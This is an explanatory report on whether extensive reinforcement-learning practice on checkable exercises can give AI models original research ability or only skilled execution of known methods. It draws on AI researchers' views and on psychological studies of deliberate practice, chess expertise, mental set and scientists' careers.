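# Does vast practice give AI the ability to do original research, or only flawless execution of known skills?

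## The question and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, on enormous numbers of exercises, such as mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks that come with tests. This practice makes the models better at such exercises, but people disagree about whether it also makes them capable of original research. Forecasts of how soon AI could automate AI research depend partly on the answer.

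The research hypothesis is that enough practice on existing tasks produces research ability, which is the ability to find new methods, questions or concepts and recognise which are worth pursuing. The execution hypothesis is that the same practice produces only the ability to carry out known methods, however quickly or accurately. A model that can only execute could still transform a laboratory's output, but people would have to supply the ideas.

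In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, illustrated the execution hypothesis by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, working through every problem and memorising every technique. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever agreed, and said that current models are like the first student, only more so. The analogy doesn't settle the question, because by Sutskever's own account the second student already had some unnamed gift. It compares two people of different talent, and doesn't show what 10,000 hours of practice would have done for the gifted one.

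### Five levels of research work

A model might manage some kinds of research work and fail at others, and the history of reinforcement learning (RL) illustrates the range. In RL, a system makes attempts, each attempt receives a score, and higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An old difficulty is that the score often comes late. A chess program, for example, learns whether it won only when the game ends. The computer scientist Richard Sutton invented temporal difference learning, which addresses this by keeping a running prediction of the final outcome. Sutton explained to Patel in September 2025, in *Richard Sutton*, that capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and the rise immediately reinforces the move. If the prediction goes from 0.50 to 0.65, the program learns from the difference of 0.15.

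1. Executing a known method: a programmer takes the published recipe for AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and runs it on another board game.
2. Combining known methods: Gerald Tesauro joined temporal difference learning to a neural network and produced TD-Gammon, which played backgammon at the level of the best human players.
3. Inventing a method for a set problem: Sutton devised temporal difference learning itself, for a difficulty that others had already described.
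4. Choosing the problem: Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto decided to study how a system could learn from reward alone, at a time when much of AI research consisted of writing human knowledge into programs.
5. Opening a field: Sutton and Barto's textbook of 1998 gave other people a common set of questions and methods. Sutton recalls in Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*, a profile from the Alberta institute where he works, that the two had told each other "This should be a field." Others have since cited the work nearly 80,000 times.

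Clearly, running the recipe is execution and the last three levels require research ability. Combination is a borderline case, because some combinations are routine and others are surprising. Even experts disagree about how to classify the same work. Sutton described AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, as in some sense a scaled-up TD-Gammon with an innovation in its search, while many observers considered it a breakthrough.

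Research taste is judgement about which problems to work on, which experiments to run and how to read the results. It matters most in choosing the problem, but it also matters earlier, since anyone inventing a method has to decide which half-formed idea is worth another week of work.

### How developers train current models

Training begins with text prediction. The developer feeds the model a vast body of writing, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, to make the token that actually came next more probable. It does this by reducing the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not practiced reaching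 a goal.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. For the exercises at issue here, developers use a verifiable reward, a score that a program can compute, such as 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. In one common version, the model makes, say, 16 attempts at the same problem. If four pass, the average score is 0.25, so each passing attempt scores 0.75 above the average and each failing attempt 0.25 below it. The training program makes every token in the passing attempts more probable and every token in the failing ones less probable, in proportion to those differences, and then moves to the next problem.

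This procedure has two consequences for the dispute. First, if all 16 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so it improves only on problems that it already solves sometimes. Researchers have directly tested whether this prevents reinforcement learning from taking a model beyond what its base model could do. Second, a shrewd early decision and a pointless later detour can receive the same reward. Sutskever pointed out that an attempt may contain hundreds of thousands of steps before anyone grades it, and that the simplest form of the method applies a single final score to all of them.

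Tasks with checkable answers are plentiful because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Software projects come with tests, mathematics problems come with answers, and a proof checker can confirm each line of a formal proof without human help. Developers can also vary old problems to make new ones, and Sutskever has heard that every company has teams that only build new training environments. Automatic checking allows training on a large scale. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and went on to generate a hundred million more.

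"Open a new field" has no such checker. The citations to Sutton and Barto's textbook took 27 years to accumulate, so a training run that relied on them would have waited that long for one reward. Whether a field opens also depends on what other people choose to do with the work. There are few examples to learn from, and nobody can rerun history to see whether someone else would have opened the field a year later. *Beyond hill climbing*, Air Street Press' account of a talk by Roberta Raileanu, who leads Google DeepMind's open-endedness team, makes the general point that researchers can search for anything they can measure but do not yet know how to measure what makes a discovery good.

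A developer could instead train the model on the ratings of experts, who can judge a research proposal in an hour. Silver and Sutton object that the model then cannot discover better strategies than its raters can appreciate. This objection is strongest for new fields, whose founding ideas often look unpromising to experts at the time.

### Sutton's argument from experience

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is the best-known critic of the idea that imitating human text leads to discovery. In a speech reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he divided discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention, in which a system generates different options, tests them and keeps what works. A text predictor produces plenty of variation but cannot tell which of its new ideas are good,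 and Sutton said of such an idea that "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost". He had earlier told Patel that language models are "about mimicking people", whereas a system that learns from experience has a goal, acts, and finds out what happens.

Silver and Sutton add that a model trained to reason from human writing 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and testing them against the world, which a model that learns only from the writing of its own period cannot do.

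The argument applies much more strongly to the base model than to the models that companies now sell. In the same speech, Sutton named AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, among systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery", because each has some way of evaluating what it produces. His premises therefore imply that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards supplies part of what imitation lacks, so his argument supports the execution hypothesis only with qualification.

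One of his doubts about the current approach concerns transfer, the improvement on one task that comes from training on another. "We're not seeing transfer anywhere," he told Patel. He argued that the standard training algorithm finds a solution to the problems it is given, but nothing in it favours a solution that also works on different problems. He also distinguished mathematics, where a prover knows the permitted steps in advance and can search among them, from experimental science, where a scientist has to learn how the world responds.

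Another doubt is that a model's progress depends on human experts to design its exercises. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and his co-founder at the start-up Oak Lab, raised this in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In his example, a company that wanted to teach a drone to navigate by echo, as bats do, would first have to hire experts who know what the right training data look like. Javed thinks that people who shift a paradigm build new abstractions from their own experience and then plan with them, and that current systems lack this skill entirely.

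Patel's main objection was that imitation and experience can work in sequence, with text prediction making a model competent enough to get some answers right and reinforcement learning then training it further. Sutton conceded that this is possible in principle. But he argued from the history of AI that researchers who began with human knowledge became attached to it and lost to those who relied on learning and computation. The history of Go supports both men. AlphaGo began with records of human games and later beat the human champions. AlphaZero, which used no human games, then beat AlphaGo.

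### The reply that exploration is learnable

Defenders of the research hypothesis answer that research is itself a skill. Much of it is deliberate exploration, or choosing the action that will teach the researcher the most. A learner can use feedback to get better at proposing experiments, estimating which would be most informative, interpreting the results and revising the plan. Developers can check some of this feedback. They can ask a model to predict the result of an experiment, run the experiment and score the prediction, or they can reward a model for reaching a target with fewer experiments. Human scientists also learn research taste from feedback that is late and noisy.

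The reply is persuasive for inventing methods and choosing experiments, where the consequences arrive within hours or weeks, but less so for choosing problems. A student given a fully specified project practises carrying it out, but to practise choosing a question, the student has to pick one and live with the result. Reinforcement learning likewise strengthens only the decisions the model made during its attempts, and in a typical exercise the problem has already been chosen. Taste also transfers only partly between subjects. General habits such as planning for surprises probably carry over, but scientists who change fields usually need long immersion before they can tell a promising experiment from a dull one.

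A separate objection is that a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Lee, in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (2026), argues that a scientist's insights begin as hunches the scientist cannot yet put into words. An AI agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, carries lessons between sessions as written notes, which cannot capture such hunches. Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), imagines a data centre full of geniuses, sealed for the equivalent of 100 years. He believes that human-like minds would emerge with entirely new sciences, but that language models with fixed weights would not, because they could not build on a wholly unfamiliar science just by having its textbook in front of them.

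This is a judgement about a thought experiment, and developers may be able to get around the problem by training the next model on what its predecessors did and found. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said learning after deployment may prove less difficult than it seems. Fixed weights matter a great deal for a field that takes years to build, though little for a method that a model can invent in an afternoon.

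### What each hypothesis predicts

The evidence comes from studies of human experts, records of scientific careers, controlled training experiments, tests of models on research tasks, AI's record in mathematics, laboratories' reports on their own work, and forecasting models.

| Where to look | Research hypothesis | Execution hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts and scientists | Long practice goes with originality | Long practice goes with performance, and originality depends on something else |
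| Problems the base model fails | Training yields solutions that the base model would not reach in any feasible number of attempts | Training makes the model find at once what the base model finds eventually |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Gains carry over to tasks unlike the exercises | Gains fade as tasks grow less like the exercises |
| Long research projects | Results keep improving after known methods run out | Results level off when known methods run out |
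| Choice of questions | Judgement improves along with skill at exercises | Judgement lags behind skill at exercises |
| Mathematics | AI introduces concepts that others go on to use | AI settles open problems with existing techniques |

Faster, cheaper and more reliable work fits both hypotheses, so a rising score on a familiar kind of test does little to show which is right. A new result is not enough by itself either. When a program can check every candidate, a system may find a new method by trying a great many and using the checker to pick out the good one. This would show that the system can invent on a set problem, but it would give almost no evidence about its taste. A result must also be new to the model. If a test's answers were in the training data, a flaw known as contamination, a high score may reflect memory, and outsiders rarely know what those data contained.

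Each hypothesis may be only partly right, since training might teach models to invent solutions to set problems without teaching them to choose good problems. The top level will take the longest to test, because companies released the first language models with large-scale training of this kind only in late 2024, and it takes longer than that to tell whether a field will last.

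## What studies of practice and expertise found

Psychologists have studied human practice for more than a century. Nearly all of their studies measured execution, such as how well a musician plays a set piece or whether a chess player finds a move the experimenter already knows. These studies show how far practice improves execution. Some also test whether very practised people can drop a familiar method when a better one exists, which is part of doing research.

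### How much practice explains

In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) argued that differences between performers, even at the top, come largely from deliberate practice. They defined this as activities designed to improve particular aspects of performance through repeated attempts and immediate feedback, ideally under a teacher's direction. Ordinary work doesn't qualify, because people who have to deliver results rely on methods they already trust. A baseball batter may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, but several hundred in a practice session of the same length.

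Their first study took place at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors nominated violin students who might become international soloists, and ten took part. The researchers compared them with ten good students from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower entry standards. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. By these estimates, the best group had practised for an average of 7,410 hours by age 18, the good group 5,301 and the music education students 3,420. Ten older violinists from two leading Berlin orchestras gave estimates averaging 7,336.

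The second study compared 12 expert pianists, who had practised for 7,606 hours, with 12 amateurs, who had practised for 1,606 hours by the same age. The experts were much faster at playing sequences of keystrokes, especially when each hand had to make different movements. Hours of practice alone accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in speed on these harder tasks.

Variance measures how widely people's scores are spread, and the share that practice explains is the square of the correlation between practice and performance. A correlation of 0 would mean that people's hours of practice don't help predict who plays better, and a correlation of 1 would mean that they predict it perfectly. The pianists' figure is high partly because the researchers chose two groups that were very far apart. They also did not assign anyone to practise more or less, so gifted children may have practised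 more. Ericsson and colleagues acknowledged that their studies could not test this possibility.

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants. The average correlation was 0.35, which means that practice explained about 12% of the variance. The share depended heavily on the field:

| Field | Participants | Variance explained by practice |
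|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,291 | 26% |
| Music | 1,259 | 21% |
| Sports | 2,633 | 18% |
| Education | 5,631 | 4% |
| Professions | 321 | Less than 1% |

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2018) later published a *Corrigendum* to the paper, and the overall figure that critics cite is now 14%.

Practice also explained more of the variation in performance when the task was predictable. It explained 24% for activities such as running, 12% for activities such as fencing, and 4% for activities such as handling an aircraft emergency. Research is much more like handling an emergency than like running, which weakens the case that vast practice would give AI the ability to do original research. However, only seven of the results came from the professions, and none of the pooled studies measured discovery.

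These percentages describe differences between people, not how much practice improves a person. If every student at a conservatory had practised for exactly 8,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though no student could have played a concerto without it.

Ericsson objected that most of the pooled studies had not measured deliberate practice. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) sets out four criteria: a qualified teacher tailors the training to the individual, and the learner can picture the goal, gets immediate feedback, and makes repeated attempts that approach the goal. The meta-analysis had included nursing students' hours in lectures and athletes' hours watching their sport on television. Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies of deliberate practice and of "purposeful practice", in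 which people work alone on specific weaknesses without regular guidance from a teacher. Practice then explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after a correction for measurement error. The 61% figure estimates what studies would find with perfect measurement, and it rests on an assumption about how badly people remember their practice.

The definition of deliberate practice was already in dispute. Two months before Ericsson and Harwell's paper appeared, Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, pointed out that Ericsson's own papers disagree about whether a teacher has to design the practice, and that the 1993 study had simply asked about solitary practice. They repeated the violin study in Cleveland with 39 students. This time the interviewers did not know each student's group, and the students did not know what the study was testing. The least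 accomplished group had again practised much less than the others, averaging 4,558 hours by age 18. But the best violinists had averaged 8,224 hours and the good ones 9,844, a difference that was not statistically significant. One of the best had practised for fewer than 4,000 hours, and one of the good ones for more than 21,000. Teacher-designed practice did not distinguish the best from the good either.

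Hours of practice distinguish serious musicians from less serious ones fairly well, but they are much worse at distinguishing outstanding musicians from good ones. Further hours can also stop helping. In a study that Ericsson and Harwell describe, older professional pianists had practised for an average of 57,739 hours and young experts for 17,927, yet the older pianists played no better. After graduating, they had mostly practised to maintain what they could already do. Ageing may have cancelled some of their gains, but the 1993 paper also reports plateaus among younger people. Typesetters with ten years' experience, for example, increased their output by 58% to 97% within 20 weeks once a bonus depended on it.

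Sutskever's comparison of the two students brings to mind the "10,000-hour rule", Malcolm Gladwell's popular version of the violin study. Ericsson rejected the rule. He saw no evidence for a magic number and estimated that winning an international piano competition takes about 25,000 hours.

Ericsson and colleagues also did not claim that practice alone produces originality. They wrote that an expert only has to master existing knowledge and techniques, whereas an eminent person also has to add something new to the field. They described this as a separate phase of development, in which people "go beyond the knowledge of their teachers". They suggested that mathematical prodigies can fail as adult mathematicians because fast mental arithmetic has little in common with insight into the structure of a problem. In this report's terms, their two studies measured execution, and in their theory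 research ability is a further achievement that requires execution first.

### What practice stores

Around 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University proposed an influential explanation of what chess players gain from practice. They argued that a master has memorized tens of thousands of familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, such as a castled king behind its row of pawns. Short-term memory can hold only a few items, but for a master each item can be a whole chunk. On recognizing a chunk, a master also recalls the moves that usually go with it, and so notices good candidates before deliberately calculating.

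In Chase and Simon's best-known experiment, reported in *Perception in Chess*, a master, a strong amateur and a beginner looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuilt it on another board. Of about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, all three players placed only a few correctly, and the master's advantage disappeared. A better general memory should have helped the master with both kinds of board.

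Later work corrected the result in two ways. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled more than a dozen experiments and found that strong players remember random positions slightly better than weak players do. This is probably because even a random board contains a few familiar groups by chance, and strong players recognise more of them. The second correction was that masters do not rely only on short-term memory. They can remember several positions in a row, and a distracting task between seeing the board and rebuilding it does little harm. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that frequently seen chunks grow into templates. A template is a large stored pattern with open slots, into which a player can quickly put the details that vary from game to game (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008, *Inflexibility of experts*).

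The theory allows for both rigid and flexible experts. Masters recognise situations and recall what to do, which seems to support the execution hypothesis. But a richer store of patterns also makes players more sensitive to small differences between positions, so they see sooner that the usual move will not work.

### Outside the practised range

If skill consists largely of stored patterns, it should help little on tasks where those patterns don't occur. The results for the Berlin pianists fit this prediction. The experts did no better than the amateurs on two tasks without musical content: pressing one of two keys in response to a signal and matching symbols to digits.

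In Chase and Ericsson's memory experiments, a college student with an ordinary memory practised recalling strings of digits for hundreds of hours and went from about 7 digits to about 80. He was a keen runner and learned to encode groups of digits as running times. When the experimenters gave him letters instead, he could recall only about 6. He had invented a method, which is more than executing a known skill, but it worked only on digits.

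Psychologists call improvement on tasks unlike the practised one far transfer. Giovanni Sala and Gobet reviewed the evidence for it in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), covering chess lessons, music lessons and exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In an earlier meta-analysis, they had found that children who took chess lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation on tests of school subjects and general thinking. But most of the studies compared these children with classmates who received nothing extra, and any new activity with an enthusiastic teacher might raise scores for a while. When studies used a comparison group that started a different activity instead, the benefits of all three kinds of training shrank towards zero.

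This is good evidence that practising one skill does not make people generally cleverer, so mathematics exercises seem less likely to produce good judgement in biology. It is less relevant to whether those exercises could produce new mathematics, since people who invent a method usually work in the field where they practised. Chess lessons are also far narrower than the mix of tasks developers train models on.

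### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Practice can also get in the way. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out exact amounts of water with three jars. For example, if jar A holds 21 units, B holds 127 and C holds 3, you can get 100 units by filling B, then pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins gave people five problems that could all be solved with the same formula, B − A − 2C.

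The next problem had two solutions. With jars A, B and C holding 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the recipe still works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20. But filling A and pouring off C once is much simpler, since 23 − 3 = 20. According to Bilalić and colleagues' account, over 80% of people missed the shorter method. In the problem after that, the jars held 28, 76 and 3 and the target was 25. The recipe gives 42, but A − C gives 25. Of those who had practised the recipe, 64% could not solve this problem, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the practice problems. Luchins called this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

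Solving five jar problems doesn't make anyone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues looked for the same effect in strong chess players. They used a position containing a "smothered mate", a famous manoeuvre in which a player sacrifices the queen to block the enemy king's last escape square. The smothered mate took five moves, but a less familiar checkmate took only three. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed the three-move win then saw a nearly identical position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

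| Level | Found the shorter win with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |

The candidate masters knew enough to find the faster checkmate, but none of them saw it while the smothered mate was available. Weaker players attempted only the second position, and those of average tournament strength all failed to solve it. The familiar solution had therefore reduced candidate masters to the level of players about three standard deviations below them. Twelve other experts, shown both solutions, predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the better one.

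Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a faster one. Those who failed to find it searched about as long as those who succeeded, so lack of effort does not explain the failures. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) tracked expert players' eyes and found that the first idea kept drawing their attention to the squares relevant to it, even when they believed they were considering alternatives. Some refused to accept that they had missed a faster mate. According to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, one player answered, "No, it is impossible", when the researchers revealed it.

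The familiar solution, a smothered mate, kept the players from finding a better one because it wins. If it had failed, they would have known to keep searching. Similarly, a model earns full reward for a program that passes its tests, even if a better method exists.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki suggested in *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986) that practice can lead to different kinds of skill. A person with routine expertise carries out a procedure quickly and accurately as long as conditions stay the same. Hatano's standard example was the abacus master, who calculates very quickly but has little need to know why the bead movements give the right answer. A person with adaptive expertise understands why the procedure works, and so can explain it, judge whether an unusual version would also work, and change it when conditions change. For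 example, a cook who knows that acid curdles hot milk can replace a missing ingredient, while one who has only memorised the recipe has to guess.

Hatano and Inagaki thought that three conditions favour adaptive expertise. The first is variation in the task. A cook can do well by repetition if the ingredients are always the same, but has to work out which steps matter if they differ from day to day. The second is freedom from heavy penalties, since people experiment less when they lose money or reputation by failing. The third is a group that values understanding above quick results, so learners ask for reasons and try to explain what they do.

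The second condition matches Ericsson and colleagues' account of paid work, in which the consequences of mistakes discourage people from trying unfamiliar methods. They mention experienced software users who keep to a small set of commands and never learn the more efficient ones. Inagaki also found that young children who had raised goldfish at home could use what they knew to make more sensible predictions about a frog, an unfamiliar animal, than children who had not. But curious children may be more likely to keep goldfish, which could explain the difference, and researchers have tested the three conditions far less than the link between practice and performance.

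The distinction between routine and adaptive expertise is useful mainly because it shows why counting hours of practice is not enough. The same 10,000 hours could produce either kind of expert, and a test under standard conditions would not distinguish them. Even adaptive expertise only partly overlaps with research ability. A cook who changes a recipe to suit new ingredients may invent a method, but is still making a dish someone else chose, while research also involves choosing the problem.

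### Does expertise make thinking rigid?

In *Reconsidering the Trade-Off Between Expertise and Flexibility* (2010), the management scholar Erik Dane proposed that as people gain experience, their mental picture of a field becomes more stable, a condition he called cognitive entrenchment. He argued that entrenched experts find it harder to adapt to new circumstances and to produce radical ideas. If this were the only effect of experience, more practice would make originality less likely.

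In several experiments, expertise seems to have hindered people. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and found that a deep change, such as a new rule about who leads each round, disrupted experts more than novices. Jennifer Wiley gave people sets of three words and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them. For *plate*, *broken* and *shot* the answer is *glass*, but to a baseball fan *plate* suggests *home*, and people who knew more about baseball did worse on such items.

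Bilalić and colleagues replied that experiments like these test experts outside their field. They argued that bridge with new rules is a different game, and that knowing baseball doesn't make anyone an expert at word puzzles. Even under the new rules, the bridge experts still beat the novices.

Their own chess experiments tested experts within their field and found the opposite relationship. In a second experiment, which used four more natural positions and asked players to find the best move, grandmasters and international masters found the better solution 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. A third experiment used 12 specialists in one line of play. They first saw a position in which a standard plan worked, then one in which a single detail ruled it out, and finally one in which the detail remained but other changes made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters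 went back to the plan. None of the seven weaker players did, although most had considered it.

These results rule out the simple claim that more expertise always means more rigidity. Dane did not make that claim, since he expected entrenchment to be weaker in people who work in changing conditions or pay attention to matters outside their field. The results are weaker evidence that practice creates flexibility, because the researchers compared different people, and players who fixate easily may never become grandmasters. Bilalić and colleagues also attribute the grandmasters' success largely to having seen the less familiar solution often enough to recall it within seconds. This shows flexibility in choosing among known methods, but the experimenters knew the right answer to every position, and the players never had to invent a new method.

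Rigidity may also depend on how clearly experts in a field can see their mistakes. Chess players usually learn within hours that a plan was bad. Philip Tetlock studied expert political scientists, whose predictions can take years to fail. According to Bilalić and colleagues, these experts discounted the evidence and kept their theories when events proved them wrong.

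## What the careers of scientists show

In the experiments on musicians and chess players, somebody always knew in advance what a good performance looked like. Scientists' careers include discoveries, so psychologists and economists have used them to ask whether people who do original work practised more than other experts, or practised differently. They usually measure success by highly cited papers and major prizes, which are only rough measures of research ability. A paper can be highly cited for a handy technique, and neither measure separates choosing a good problem from solving it cleverly.

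### Hits and attempts

The psychologist Dean Simonton spent decades counting the works of eminent creators. He found that the people with the most major works had usually also produced the most work overall, and he proposed the equal-odds rule, that successes rise in proportion to attempts. Under this rule, a scientist's hundredth paper has about the same chance of success as the tenth. Scientific American's *Why Creativity Is a Numbers Game* explains that creators have some sense of an idea's value but cannot know beforehand which ideas will prove fruitful.

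Suppose each paper has a 2% chance of becoming a major hit. A scientist who writes *n* papers will have 0.02 × *n* hits on average, and a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of at least one. A scientist who writes 50 papers will have one hit on average and a 64% chance of at least one. A scientist who writes 500 will have ten on average and is almost certain to have at least one. Luck alone also makes equally good scientists look very different. Of 100 people who each write 50 papers, about 36 will have no hits and about 8 will have three or more.

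The rule counts somewhat against the research hypothesis. If practice improved research taste, experienced scientists should succeed with a larger share of their papers, but under the rule they only produce more papers. However, a scientist who has learned to spot dead ends early may finish more papers, and this improvement in taste would look like higher productivity. Heavier administrative duties could also offset the benefits of better taste.

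The evidence within careers is mixed. The economist Matt Clancy, whom Scott H. Young (2023) quotes, points out that scientists' papers receive fewer citations on average as the scientists get older. Yet Liu and coauthors found that any paper, from any stage of a career, is about equally likely to be its author's most cited. Both findings can be true if the decline mostly affects scientists' ordinary papers rather than their best ones.

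High-impact work also comes in clusters. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) describe research on these "hot streaks" among 20,040 scientists, 4,377 film directors and 2,016 artists. The streaks consistently followed several years of work in other disciplines, genres or styles. We would not expect this pattern if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

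*Strict Equal Odds* proposes a test of whether some people have better odds than others, based on how much scientists' numbers of hits vary. If everyone has 500 papers and a 2% hit rate, chance alone produces a variance of 500 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 9.8, or a standard deviation of about 3 hits. If the real numbers vary more than that, people probably differ in their hit rates. If they vary significantly less, that is evidence against the equal-odds rule itself. The paper tries the test on published data about brainstorming, divergent thinking and scientific productivity, and concludes that the rule is a useful baseline, which is a weaker claim than that everyone has the same odds.

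### Unusual combinations

Variety might matter more than the number of attempts. Uzzi et al. (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked for signs of this in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. For each pair of journals cited together, they compared how often the pair occurred in that year's papers with how often it occurred after they shuffled the citations at random. They expressed the difference as a z score, the number of standard deviations above or below the random average. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z score of 21.55 with *Experientia*, a very common pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, a rare one.

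They then classified each paper in two ways. Its typical pairs were conventional if its median z score was in the upper half for all papers. It had unusual pairs if at least about a tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance would predict. A hit was a paper in the top 5% for citations eight years after publication. For papers from 1990 to 2000, the hit rates were:

| Typical pairs | With unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
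|---|---|---|
| More conventional | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers added a few surprising sources to a very familiar base. Papers with unusual pairs of sources but without that base did hardly better than the 5% average, so a researcher who combined sources at random would gain little. Citations peaked for papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality, and the overall pattern held across fields and decades.

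The study measured how papers combine existing knowledge and the impact of those combinations, which is only part of research ability. It also used journals as a stand-in for ideas, which is crude. The figures do not show that adding an unusual reference would improve a paper, since able researchers may both read more widely and write better papers.

Groups of three or more authors included unusual pairs in 49.7% of their papers, compared with 36.1% for single authors. The economist Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the study, had earlier proposed a theory that could explain the difference. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. People respond by training for longer and specialising more narrowly, so they need collaborators who know what they don't. Jones called this the burden of knowledge, and argued that it can explain longer doctorates and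 growing collaboration and could slow long-run economic growth.

Other causes could produce the same trends. *Against the burden of knowledge* compares science to a car that uses more fuel without speeding up to match. The car may be climbing a hill, but its engine may also be worn, and scientific institutions may similarly be wasting the extra people and money. Even if Jones is right, the theory explains why research requires long study, not why only some of the people who complete that study become original.

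### Who enters a field after a star dies

If original work depended most on long practice in a field, the field's established researchers should be best placed to renew it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still publishing or receiving grants. It compares 3,076 subfields in which these scientists had been active with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

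Relative to the comparison subfields, publications by the stars' former collaborators fell by about 21%, while publications by people who had never collaborated with the star rose by about 9%. The rise was steepest, at about 38%, among papers that later ranked in the top 1% for citations, and there was no rise among papers in the bottom quarter.

Most of this growth came from scientists who had previously worked in other fields. Few contributors were beginners or the star's established competitors. The scientists from other fields drew on literature from outside the subfield but worked on its central problems, and their papers usually added to earlier approaches without overturning them. They therefore showed something closer to the ability to do research in an existing field than the ability to open a new one.

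This design gives better evidence of cause than comparing careers does, because a death, particularly a sudden one, has little to do with the state of the star's research area. But it shows the effect of losing a star rather than of practising in another field, and some of the outsiders may have been able to contribute for years but stayed away. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on US National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and another three had edited journals, so direct control over funding and publication cannot explain much of the pattern. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. They also caution against extending the results to fields with very different teams, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

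### Early specialists and Nobel laureates

Güllich and colleagues, who include Macnamara and Hambrick from the debate over deliberate practice, asked what distinguishes the very best adults from those just below them. Their review covers 19 datasets and 34,839 top performers in science, music, sport, chess and other professions. It includes three comparisons of Nobel laureates in the sciences with other distinguished scientists:

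| Laureates | Comparison group | How the laureates differed |
|---|---|---|
| 330 in physics and chemistry | 1,595 nominees who had not won | Lower citation rankings in their early years |
| 45 from Germany | 307 winners of the top national science award | Fewer student scholarships, later first professorships, more experience in other disciplines |
| 510 in the sciences | 2,900 people honoured by Britain's Royal Society or the US National Academy of Sciences | More activities outside science |

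The review reports these differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For scientists, *d* was 0.58 for broader practice and 0.41 for slower early progress. If both groups follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.58 means a randomly chosen laureate has broader experience than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 66% of the time. The effects are moderate, and many laureates do not fit the pattern.

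World-class athletes had also practised their main sport less than national-class athletes had. The datasets on laureates don't count hours of practice, so the evidence on scientists is about the kind of practice, not the amount. Simonton's study of 911 operas by 59 composers is the closest parallel in creative work. Operas tended to be less successful when the composer had already written more works in the same genre, but more successful when the composer had written more across all genres.

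Early success is still a good sign. Nearly 90% of top junior and top senior athletes are different people, but juniors who reach international championships are about 49 times as likely as other athletes to reach them as seniors. Most senior champions come from those other athletes only because there are so many more of them.

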